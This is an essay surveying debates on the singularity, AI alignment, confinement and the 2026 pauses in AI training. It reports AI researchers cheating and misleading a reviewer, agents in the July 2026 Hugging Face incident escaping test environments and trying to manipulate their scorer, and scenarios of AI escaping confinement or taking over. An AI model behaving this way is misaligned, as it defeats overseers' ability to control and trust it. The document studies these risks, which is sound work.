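According to Dung, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a machine better than us at all other reasoning should also be better at moral reasoning. People can ask whether their goals are worthwhile, so a superintelligence could too, and it should recognize that turning the universe into paperclips is not worthwhile. Another philosopher, Peter Railton, cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If he is right, engineers might be unable to remove a machine's moral sense without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton's objection is more troubling for pessimists because it concerns how machines would probably turn out, so it could hold even if bad ones are possible.

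Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in acting on their conclusions. It could reconsider its goal but would usually keep it, for the same reason Bostrom's paperclip machine would resist having its goal changed.

But people do change their final goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems doubtful, since people go on hunger strikes for causes they discovered as adults. He also suggests, more plausibly, that machines may differ from people in this respect. But then the reply depends on how engineers build the machines, rather than on any general fact about intelligence.

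Another objection comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström. A superintelligence would be motivated to act morally if there are objective moral truths, if it could discover them, and if nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without being motivated to do it. The last claim is known as *moral internalism*. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, because people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism.

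Dung accepts the premises for the sake of argument but denies that they make anyone safer. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They would say that the professor isn't sincerely judging that anything is right, since on their view a sincere judgement would motivate him. They would have to say the same of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, so internalism doesn't rule out such a machine.

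He also gives some positive evidence for the thesis. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to do whatever earns a high reward, and engineers can reward almost anything. Systems that play video games have become very good at pointless goals, such as collecting points by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether this extends to the abilities a superintelligence would need, since learning to cope with the whole world might require more particular goals than mastering one game does.

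### Values learned from human writing

Language models learn most of what they know from human writing, which is full of human values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them. A model that completes the sentence "Killing innocent people is ..." will almost certainly choose something like "wrong", because that is how people write. If someone asks it to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, it won't suggest using human bodies as raw material, since nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

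He adds that an agent with one overriding goal would be hopeless in the real world, because it would have too many options to evaluate. Even an answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take

$$10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000}$$

different forms, far more than any computer could check. Language models cope by considering only plausible continuations, and according to Heylighen their sense of what is plausible includes a sense of what is acceptable.

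This is a good explanation of why chatbots have fairly decent values by default. But the large number of possibilities doesn't rule out a single-minded machine. Chess programs can't examine every possible game either, and they still play only to win, using shortcuts to choose which moves to examine. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips could also use shortcuts, including ones learned from human writing. After training models on human writing, developers also train them with rewards, which can teach them to pursue goals that were never recommended in that writing.

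### How to give a machine values

Chalmers assumes that AI systems will have goals or preferences, though he admits this may be treating them too much like people. He also considers systems that answer questions or carry out tasks without goals of their own. Such systems might be safer in responsible hands, but he expects that someone would eventually build more independent ones. That was a good guess, since developers have turned models that answered questions into agents that work alone for hours.

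Programmers could try to write values into a system directly. If the system follows decision theory, it has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. The system chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average number, so whoever writes the function controls the system's goals. Writing it is hard because people can't list everything they care about or put a number on each item.

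With learning, engineers don't need such a list, but they have less control. They choose the starting state, the learning method and what to reward, and get whatever values result. Chalmers worries most about artificial evolution, because systems that have survived by reproducing are not especially likely to defer to another species. Reward can go wrong less obviously, because trainers can directly reward what a system does but not why it does it. For example, a child whose parents punish lying may learn to be honest or just to avoid getting caught.

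Chalmers wants AI to value human survival and to obey human commands. He also suggests two ways for it to share our other values. It could value the things we value, such as peace and scientific progress, or it could value the fulfilment of our values, whatever they are.

Valuing fulfilment is dangerous because changing what people want may be easier than giving it to them. Suppose people want 100 things and the machine can provide 60. It could work for years to provide the other 40, or reach 100% fulfilment immediately by persuading people to stop wanting them. The designers could have it fulfil only the values people have today, but that would also preserve today's moral mistakes.

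A machine that valued the same things we do would have no such reason to manipulate us, but it might compete with us for them. For example, if it valued scientific discovery for its own sake, it might want all the laboratories for its own experiments.

### Keeping good values

Even if the first AI+ had good values, a small failure rate in each generation could add up to a large one over many generations, as in the earlier example of 49 generations. A system normally has a reason to give its successors its own goals, since they will then work for what it wants. But it may lack the skill to do so, and a more intelligent successor may be hard for it to understand.

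Yudkowsky and others have proposed *provably friendly AI* as a solution. Its designers would prove that the first system will always have certain benign values, and that any system with those values will create only systems that share them. By induction, every later generation would be benign. Chalmers thinks it is optimistic to expect AI+ or AI++ to arrive this way, but he regards it as an ideal to aim for.

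The Riemann proof shows that computers can check an argument millions of lines long. But experts had already agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and there is no agreed formal definition of "benign". If the definition were wrong, even a flawless proof would guarantee the wrong values in every generation.

Chalmers suggests that, without a proof, we should do our best to give the first AI+ our values and then leave it to work out how to preserve them. This makes some sense, since the AI+ would be better at that than we are. But any mistake in its values would affect its attempt to prevent later mistakes.

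### Relying on law

Robin Hanson would rely on law more than on shared values. He compares the conflict between people and machines to the one between old and young people, in which the old want to keep their power. In Chalmers's account of the proposal, older generations would use legal contracts to pay younger ones to preserve certain loyalties. Retired people already depend on something like this, since younger workers could easily overpower them but mostly respect their pensions and property.

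Chalmers argued earlier that a powerful machine would have little incentive to obey our laws. He also objects that people may not have enough to offer a machine that could gain more by ignoring them. He mentions meetings between indigenous peoples and invaders, where even two groups of humans often failed to honour common rules. Hanson's proposal still requires machines to have suitable values, because whether they would accept our payments and respect our courts depends on what they want. It is more likely to work early on, when machines still need human cooperation and would lose something by breaking a contract.

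### Using AI to align AI

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested something close to Chalmers's idea of leaving the job to the machines. They had AI researchers built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception, power seeking and flattering users by agreeing with them. Five AI researchers worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each for about half an hour on a single chip and shared their results. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

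The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also improved results on a test the AI researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems, and the best AI method beat the best human method on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had one attempt and the AI researchers had about 150. The improvements were far from complete. In two runs on flattery with the full set-up, the AI researchers closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

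Another experiment more closely resembled an intelligence explosion, because a weaker system trained a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

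Chen and Kirchner did the work at Anthropic, so the 72% is one of the few figures of this kind from a developer. It comes from scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it doesn't mean the model misbehaves in 28% of ordinary conversations. But even with all the company's alignment training, the model fell well short of a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues found that the AI researchers had cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight the AI researcher tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of these became a winning method. The system that checked for cheating was itself Opus 4.8, and it may have missed some.

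The more basic limit is that the AI researchers worked on problems people already knew how to measure. They need a score to improve, but a stronger system might fail in ways nobody has yet seen. Some failures may also appear only after days of work. In 48 hours, an AI researcher could run at most 96 half-hour experiments in sequence, but it couldn't finish one that takes three days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than ability. They also didn't test whether the better behaviour survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable.

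*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how using AI to do alignment research could go wrong even if the AI systems don't cheat and a solution exists. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so AI systems could produce convincing work with a systematic error that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The developers would then build a misaligned successor, confident that it was safe, which would be worse than a plain failure they knew about.

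### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-known recent case of AI agents pursuing something their makers didn't intend. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, said the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers to their test, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage and try to swap it. She was surprised by how obsessively they thought about the scorer.

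A natural explanation is that training had rewarded high scores, so the agents had learned to care about scores more than the tasks. If so, training had again rewarded behaviour without controlling motives, this time in systems far more capable than the ones that moved in circles.

The incident challenges Heylighen's argument that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from what users ask, since nobody asked these agents to tamper with the scoring. He could reply that people also cheat on tests and the agents may have learned it from them. That would support his claim that models absorb human values, but it would make the claim less reassuring.

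Thorstad had argued a month earlier that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to what the arguments for catastrophe require, and that any current language model could explain why such a goal was a mistake. The agents could probably have explained why breaking into a company is wrong, but they did it anyway, which fits Dung's point that a system can know something is wrong without caring. Thorstad's main point still holds, though, because wanting a good score is very different from wanting to rule the world.

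The evidence about motives is also weaker than the evidence about what happened. The investigators had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't think it deceived them, but Axios reports that this can't be confirmed. The agents also shared a message board, so their actions aren't independent cases, and a few could have started the scheme and the others copied them. But OpenAI has said that its staff noticed agents behaving unexpectedly and breaking out of test environments as early as May, so July was not the only occasion.

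### From current systems to superintelligence

Tests of current systems are best at detecting common failures. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test conversations. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. So the test can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Developers can find and correct most failures of this kind, but a single failure by a superintelligence might be catastrophic.

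The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use, but a system intelligent enough to notice that it is being tested might behave differently during the test. Like the machine calculating pi, it might also behave well only until it could overpower people.

Evidence about current systems is therefore mostly evidence about the methods that produced them. If developers built a superintelligence with the same methods, the agents' focus on the scorer would be a serious warning, and the success of 2,400 training examples would be a modest reason for hope. In an intelligence explosion, however, machines would keep inventing new methods, and both results might no longer apply after a few generations.

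## Whether the explosion could be slowed or contained

If safety methods might stop working after a few generations of machines, people have a reason to leave more time between generations, or to keep each new system confined until they have studied it. Chalmers considered both ideas. He also thought that if the singularity never came, it would most likely be because someone had decided against it.

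### Deciding not to go on

Chalmers thought that defeaters were a more serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion than diminishing returns. Motivational defeaters include unwillingness and prevention by legal, financial or military means. He wasn't sure that such means would work indefinitely.

Suppose that ten groups are able to build AI+, and that each has a 95% chance of holding back in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back for ten years is

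$$0.95^{10 \times 10} \approx 0.006$$

Even if each of ten groups independently had a 99% chance of holding back each year, the chance that all of them would hold back for ten years would be only 37%, because restraint fails if any group goes ahead even once. Competition makes restraint harder, because a group that holds back may just lose its lead, as the people Chalmers met at West Point feared. An agreement would help by tying the groups' decisions together. If a single treaty bound all ten groups and had a 95% chance of surviving each year, the chance that it would last ten years would be about 60%.

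The machines might also decide not to build more intelligent successors. A machine that wanted paperclips but couldn't be sure its successor would want them too would have its own alignment problem, and so the same reason for caution as people have. This is limited comfort, since a machine that stopped the explosion at AI+ would still be more intelligent than any person and might still have bad goals.

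### A cautious explosion

Engineers could try to make AI systems reluctant to create further systems. In what Chalmers calls a "cautious intelligence explosion", the first AI and AI+ systems place a strong negative value on doing so. People study these systems and, if satisfied, create related ones that are willing to build a more intelligent generation. That generation starts out with the same reluctance, so the process stops again until people have studied the new systems.

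Chalmers calls this plan very far from foolproof. It requires less engineering than giving a machine all our values, because it depends mainly on one value. But it is hard to define what counts as creating a further system. A machine might rewrite part of itself, or advise a human team that was building its successor, and the designers would have to decide in advance whether it should be averse to those things. The plan also slows only the people who adopt it.

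### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers also proposes building early systems inside virtual worlds, or simulated environments running on a computer. Unlike a robot, which competes with us for space and energy and can hurt people directly, a simulated system can act freely within its own world. People can watch how it behaves in many situations before they give it access to the real world. In the ideal case, which he calls a "leakproof singularity", nothing would leak out of the simulation, and several generations of AI+ could develop inside it.

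He then argues that this ideal is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system that has no effect on us is of no use to us. People must at least observe it, and what they observe will influence what they do next, including whether they give it more access. Most of the benefits people hope for, such as new medicines, also require something to come out of the simulation, so making the system more useful means confining it less.

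People would also have to stop information from getting in. Chalmers says that they shouldn't communicate with the systems or let them learn about humans, and that the virtual world's inhabitants would learn something about its designers even from its design. He concludes that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would.

Developers of modern AI break these rules from the start. They train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and connect agents to the internet and company computers to make them more useful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their test environment though they were far less capable than AI++. Better security might have stopped them, but the case suggests that confinement could fail much earlier than Chalmers's argument implies.

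Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds for AI and early AI+, because they would probably work for a while and would be safer than robots. They would also slow an explosion, since the systems inside could use only as much computing power as their hosts provided. Simulating a physical world in detail would take a lot of computing power. A design that needs less gives the world simple physics and runs its inhabitants' minds as separate programs. If the inhabitants examined their own heads, they would not find brains that explained their behaviour, and he expects they would become dualists. They would also find it hard to improve minds they couldn't locate, which makes the design safer.

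If the inhabitants turned out badly, people could leave them in isolation. Chalmers thinks that switching off conscious systems would be a form of genocide, but he sees nothing to stop people from slowing the simulation down. If it ran at a thousandth of its normal speed, less than nine hours would pass inside for every year outside, so people could spend several years working on the problem.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in the 2012 symposium that people should never release a confined AI, even if they had reason to think it benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He thought it was probably inevitable that someone would produce an unconfined AI+, so it would be better if the first one were benign. On this view, confinement is a way to test a system before release, and the testers have only until their least careful competitor releases an unconfined one.

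### The AI Nanny

In the same symposium, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would watch for further attempts to build AI+ and stop them until people understood the process and its risks better. If it worked, it would no longer matter whether all ten groups wanted to hold back.

Chalmers replied that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI system of the same intelligence. By the time its makers finished a nanny at one level, someone else would have an ordinary system at the next level, making the nanny obsolete. If an ordinary system took ten years and a nanny of the same level took thirteen, the nanny's makers would have to work 1.3 times as fast as everyone else to finish at the same time. A worldwide project with far more resources than any other might manage this, but Chalmers doubted that countries could coordinate so well. He also warned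 that a single breakaway project could make the outcome worse than if nobody had tried.

His objection assumes that a slightly more intelligent system would defeat the nanny, but a nanny that ran on most of the world's computers might control a cleverer rival that had only a few. However, governments that could put most of the world's computers under one project could probably also enforce an ordinary ban, so the nanny may be feasible mainly in a world where a ban would be enough.

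### Calls for a ban or a slower pace

Most proposals since then have relied on human agreement. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause some of their work whenever a model fails. Other developers would pause related work too, and all would resume once they had adequate safeguards.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the stricter *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Coordinated pausing, by contrast, lets work continue until a test shows danger. Because experts disagree so widely, the prohibition could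 last a very long time.

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress and linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that in 2023 he had thought slowing down made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

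His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
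- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Altman now said he agreed with Amodei and supported giving independent evaluators access.

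Others questioned the companies' motives. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether this was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. The question had some basis. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position has a commercial reason to train less. It could also be sincerely worried, and outsiders couldn't tell its motive from how heavily it used its chips.

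### The pauses of 2026

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It paused again in September after another model got onto the internet without permission. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, this pause covered the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and OpenAI said it hurt the company's competitive position.

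Anthropic's main delay came later and, according to Amodei, did not follow any incident. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than a hundred others, and says it will wait longer if its safeguards are not good enough by January.

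The company is also trying out a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend the wait.

This is close to Chalmers's cautious explosion, except that the restraint comes from a rule for the company and not from the machine's values. In the earlier example, reaching AI++ took 49 generations with gains of 10% each, or 12 generations with gains of 50%. If each generation has to wait before it can work on the next, the waits alone add up to:

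| Waiting period | Gains of 10% (48 waits) | Gains of 50% (11 waits) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.8 years | 5 months |
| 60 days | 7.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 90 days | 11.8 years | 2.7 years |

A fairly short wait could stretch an intelligence explosion from months to years. It would also rule out the extreme case in which the rounds of improvement get shorter without limit. But older models could continue the research during each wait, which would recover some of the lost time. The proposed law also covers only models much more capable than earlier ones. A company could avoid it by making many small improvements, unless the agency compared each model with the last one that had to wait.

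On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

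A limit like this needs a measure of intelligence. Among other tests, OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next piece of text. If the model gives each piece that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity is easy to compute, but its weakness as a safety limit is that two systems could predict text equally well while only one had the tools and training to act on its own for days.

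### What governments have done

In September President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Another Associated Press report called it an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

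The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither measure limits what anyone may build. The channel could still help if it stopped one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack.

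Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone. This was also Chalmers's worry about a breakaway project. Besides the waiting period, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists four things Amodei wants the law to require:

- risk assessments when a company starts to train a leading model or use it internally, as well as when it releases one
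- tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power for regulators to block unacceptable risks
- embedded evaluators at every leading company
- a block on models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety

He gives no figures for those levels. Until someone does, it is hard to tell whether the last rule would stop anything.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that calls for new restrictions are growing and that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift. So far, the states have done most of the regulating.

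### The case against slowing down

One argument against slowing down is that rivals would build superintelligence instead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone else. It also argues that democracies have a large advantage in computing power, thanks partly to limits on chip exports, and mainly need to avoid wasting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

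Amodei combines the two positions by treating the American lead as time that can be used for safety. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a summary in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site. A law that made only American companies wait 60 days with each generation of models could use up a lead of about six months in three generations, if the waits held back all progress. He therefore also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and data centres. Such limits would make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they might also make China less willing to cooperate.

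Another objection to slowing down is that people would die waiting for cures. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks the benefits are a reason to slow down only as much as safety requires.

Other opponents doubt the danger. In 2012, McDermott thought that environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was a more important topic than the singularity. Someone who accepts Thorstad's case that self-improvement would fade out could add that slowing AI gives up real benefits to prevent an explosion that was never going to happen. But this argument is a weaker reply to Amodei than to Chalmers, because the Hugging Face attack didn't depend on an explosion.

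Some people also distrust whoever would be in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks the rules would protect the companies already in the lead, which can afford the lawyers.

The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but this also draws them into the race. He believes those practices are still far from adequate, in which case spreading them does not justify drawing companies into the race. Amodei accepts that leading speeds up the whole field but thinks the influence is worth it. He says competitors often adopt a safety practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it.

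### Do the pauses support Chalmers?

The pauses support his view that motivation is the most likely obstacle, since the companies chose to stop these training runs and were not forced to by the laws of physics or a shortage of ideas. The pauses also count a little against his expectation that competition would push developers to ignore safety constraints, because two of the leading companies accepted delays while their rivals kept working. Freedom Bunker says that Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

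But none of the pauses was a defeater, because the companies only postponed building more intelligent systems. Chalmers allows decades for each step after human-level AI, and a six-week delay is about 1% of one decade. OpenAI's pauses also followed embarrassing failures, so it had reasons to stop that had little to do with superintelligence.

The companies' requests for binding rules suggest that they feel the pressure Chalmers described. OpenAI wants common standards partly so that careful companies don't fall behind faster ones. Holding back for a few weeks with a strong model already on sale is much easier than doing so for a year while a competitor takes the lead. Anthropic's promise to extend its delay if necessary would be harder to keep if a rival had overtaken it by January.

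## What place humans would have afterwards

Chalmers sees four possibilities for people once superintelligence exists: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He rejects extinction, violent or not, on grounds of self-interest. In isolation, people and machines would have little to do with one another, perhaps because one group lived in its own virtual world. In inferiority, they would share a world in which the machines were far more capable. In integration, people would become superintelligent themselves.

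Chalmers prefers integration, mostly by elimination. He thinks many people would dislike isolation because it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. He thinks inferiority could make our lives much less significant, and may be unworkable because the machines would think so much faster. To a machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person, a ten-second pause in a conversation would seem to last nearly four months.

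A large difference in speed would make it hard for people and machines to be equals, but they could still live together. A computer already runs through hundreds of millions of cycles between keystrokes and does other work in the meantime. Chalmers also allows that being inferior to the machines might be more attractive if they valued our happiness above everything else. It is harder to say whether a life under their care would be worth less.

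### Life with nothing left to do

Nick Bostrom takes up this question in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most imagined utopias are "shallow", because people still have problems and just handle them better. In a deep utopia, nobody needs to work and nothing important is scarce. It is also "post-instrumental", which according to *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) means that AI could do almost anything better than us, including enriching our own lives. You wouldn't need to exercise if a pill kept you just as fit, or study a language if a device could put it in your head.

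Bostrom is optimistic overall, because even if such lives had less meaning, they could contain immense pleasure. The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that pleasure is enough. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, and thought people would have reasons not to plug in, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are. But people in a deep utopia could have real friends and climb real mountains, and would lack only the need to do anything.

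Arena Magazine's *a solved world* lists several sources of purpose that Bostrom considers, such as honouring traditions, making the universe more interesting, and a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs you in particular to do something. If a friend asks you to speak at her wedding, it doesn't matter that a machine could give a better speech. Similarly, people still play chess because they want to, even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

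Discovery is a harder case. A mathematician who proves a theorem that a machine proved last year can still enjoy understanding it, but she adds nothing to what is known. She has lost little if she mainly wanted to understand, but most of what she worked for if she wanted to contribute. So Bostrom's suggestions are a good reply to the claim that inferiority would make our lives empty, but they don't restore our ability to affect the wider world.

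People in a deep utopia could change human nature, so they might remove the wish to be needed. This would resemble the earlier example of a machine that fulfilled people's values by changing them, though it is less objectionable if people choose the change for themselves. Arena Magazine complains that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare, and argues that any humans who lived to see such a world would change. If they did, they might become integrated with the machines instead of remaining inferior to them.

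### Losing influence without a takeover

Bostrom's utopia also has to last. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improved only step by step and no machine ever tried to seize power. They think that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people:

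| System | Why it serves people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and buy most of the products | Machines do the work, so wages stop paying for what people want |
| Culture | Ideas need human hosts, and ideas that ruin their hosts tend to die out | Machines create and spread ideas among themselves |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate | Governments tax AI companies and use machines to keep order |

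In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. If machines replace workers, both figures could fall a long way. Companies that insist on human oversight would lose business to companies that don't, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals, so even people who saw the danger would have reasons to go along with the change. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so better alignment of individual systems would not solve the problem.

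Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Some arithmetic shows how one could lead to the other. Suppose human incomes rise tenfold while the whole economy grows a thousandfold, and machines do the rest of the spending. People now do 1% of it. If everyone spends the same share of their budget on land and energy, people can buy 1% of the land and energy, although they are ten times richer on paper. They might have endless entertainment and too little farmland. (They could protect themselves by spending more of their income on food, or by keeping legal ownership of the land.)

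Governments could respond by taxing the machines' output and distributing the proceeds, but people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer relied on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to work.

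*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will be uninterrupted. The pauses of 2026 show that companies can interrupt it, though so far only for weeks. Gradual change would also give people time to notice and vote for corrections while they still had power. The loss of power would be permanent only if all of these attempts failed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that many might fail because companies could use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. That makes permanent disempowerment plausible but doesn't show that it is likely.

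People's lack of power is a better argument against inferiority than Chalmers's worry about significance. People could probably find enough to do in a world that machines ran for their benefit, but they would have little power to keep it running that way. Integration would let the people who took part continue to contribute to the economy and defend their interests. Anyone who didn't integrate would be inferior to the enhanced people as well as to the machines.

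### Insiders and outsiders

People who stayed behind might not understand what was happening. Hutter (2012) asks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* what an explosion would look like to *outsiders*, the ordinary humans watching it, and to *insiders*, the software minds taking part.

In an *inward* explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into more and more efficient computers. Outsiders could at first record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until they could measure only crude physical properties. They might not even recognise messages as messages, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. In an *outward* explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers. Outsiders would have to compete for that matter or flee, and the computers could soon be spreading too fast for them to escape. So isolation could work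 only if the explosion stayed inward.

Insiders might not notice an explosion either. If a virtual world and all the minds in it run twice as fast, nothing inside seems to change, and the outside world appears to slow down. If the insiders use the extra computing power to add more inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent. Hutter wonders in what sense intelligence has exploded if nobody can observe it.

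Chalmers replied that insiders and outsiders would both probably notice something. An inward explosion would probably affect the outside world, and an outward one would involve at least a brief period of contact, or else sudden death, though he agreed that outsiders probably couldn't observe the whole process. Insiders could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up, and better algorithms would change the quality of their thinking as well as its speed. This last point seems decisive for an explosion of intelligence rather than speed, because a mind that could suddenly solve problems it had failed at for years would know that something had changed, even if every clock around it had sped up too.

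### Becoming superintelligent

Integration could start with enhancements such as brain implants, but Chalmers thinks people would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely to keep up with machines in the long run. Hutter expects the same, because the artificial part of an enhanced brain could keep growing until the biological part was no longer needed.

Chalmers would ideally like the first AI+ to be *human-based*, meaning an enhanced person or an emulation of one. Such a system would probably keep its human source's basic values, and people at least understand human failings. But emulations might care more about each other than about people with bodies, and designers might make many copies of one person or adjust a copy's values. Human values also include those of tyrants, so it would matter a great deal who was enhanced or emulated first.

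Uploading could take several forms:

| Form | Method | What happens to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive | Freeze the brain, slice it, record each layer's neurons and connections, and load the result into a computer model | Destroyed |
| Gradual | Tiny devices each learn to imitate a neuron, then take its place | Replaced bit by bit |
| Nondestructive | Scan a living brain in enough detail to copy it | Survives |
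| Reconstructive | A superintelligence works backwards from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's memories | May be long gone |

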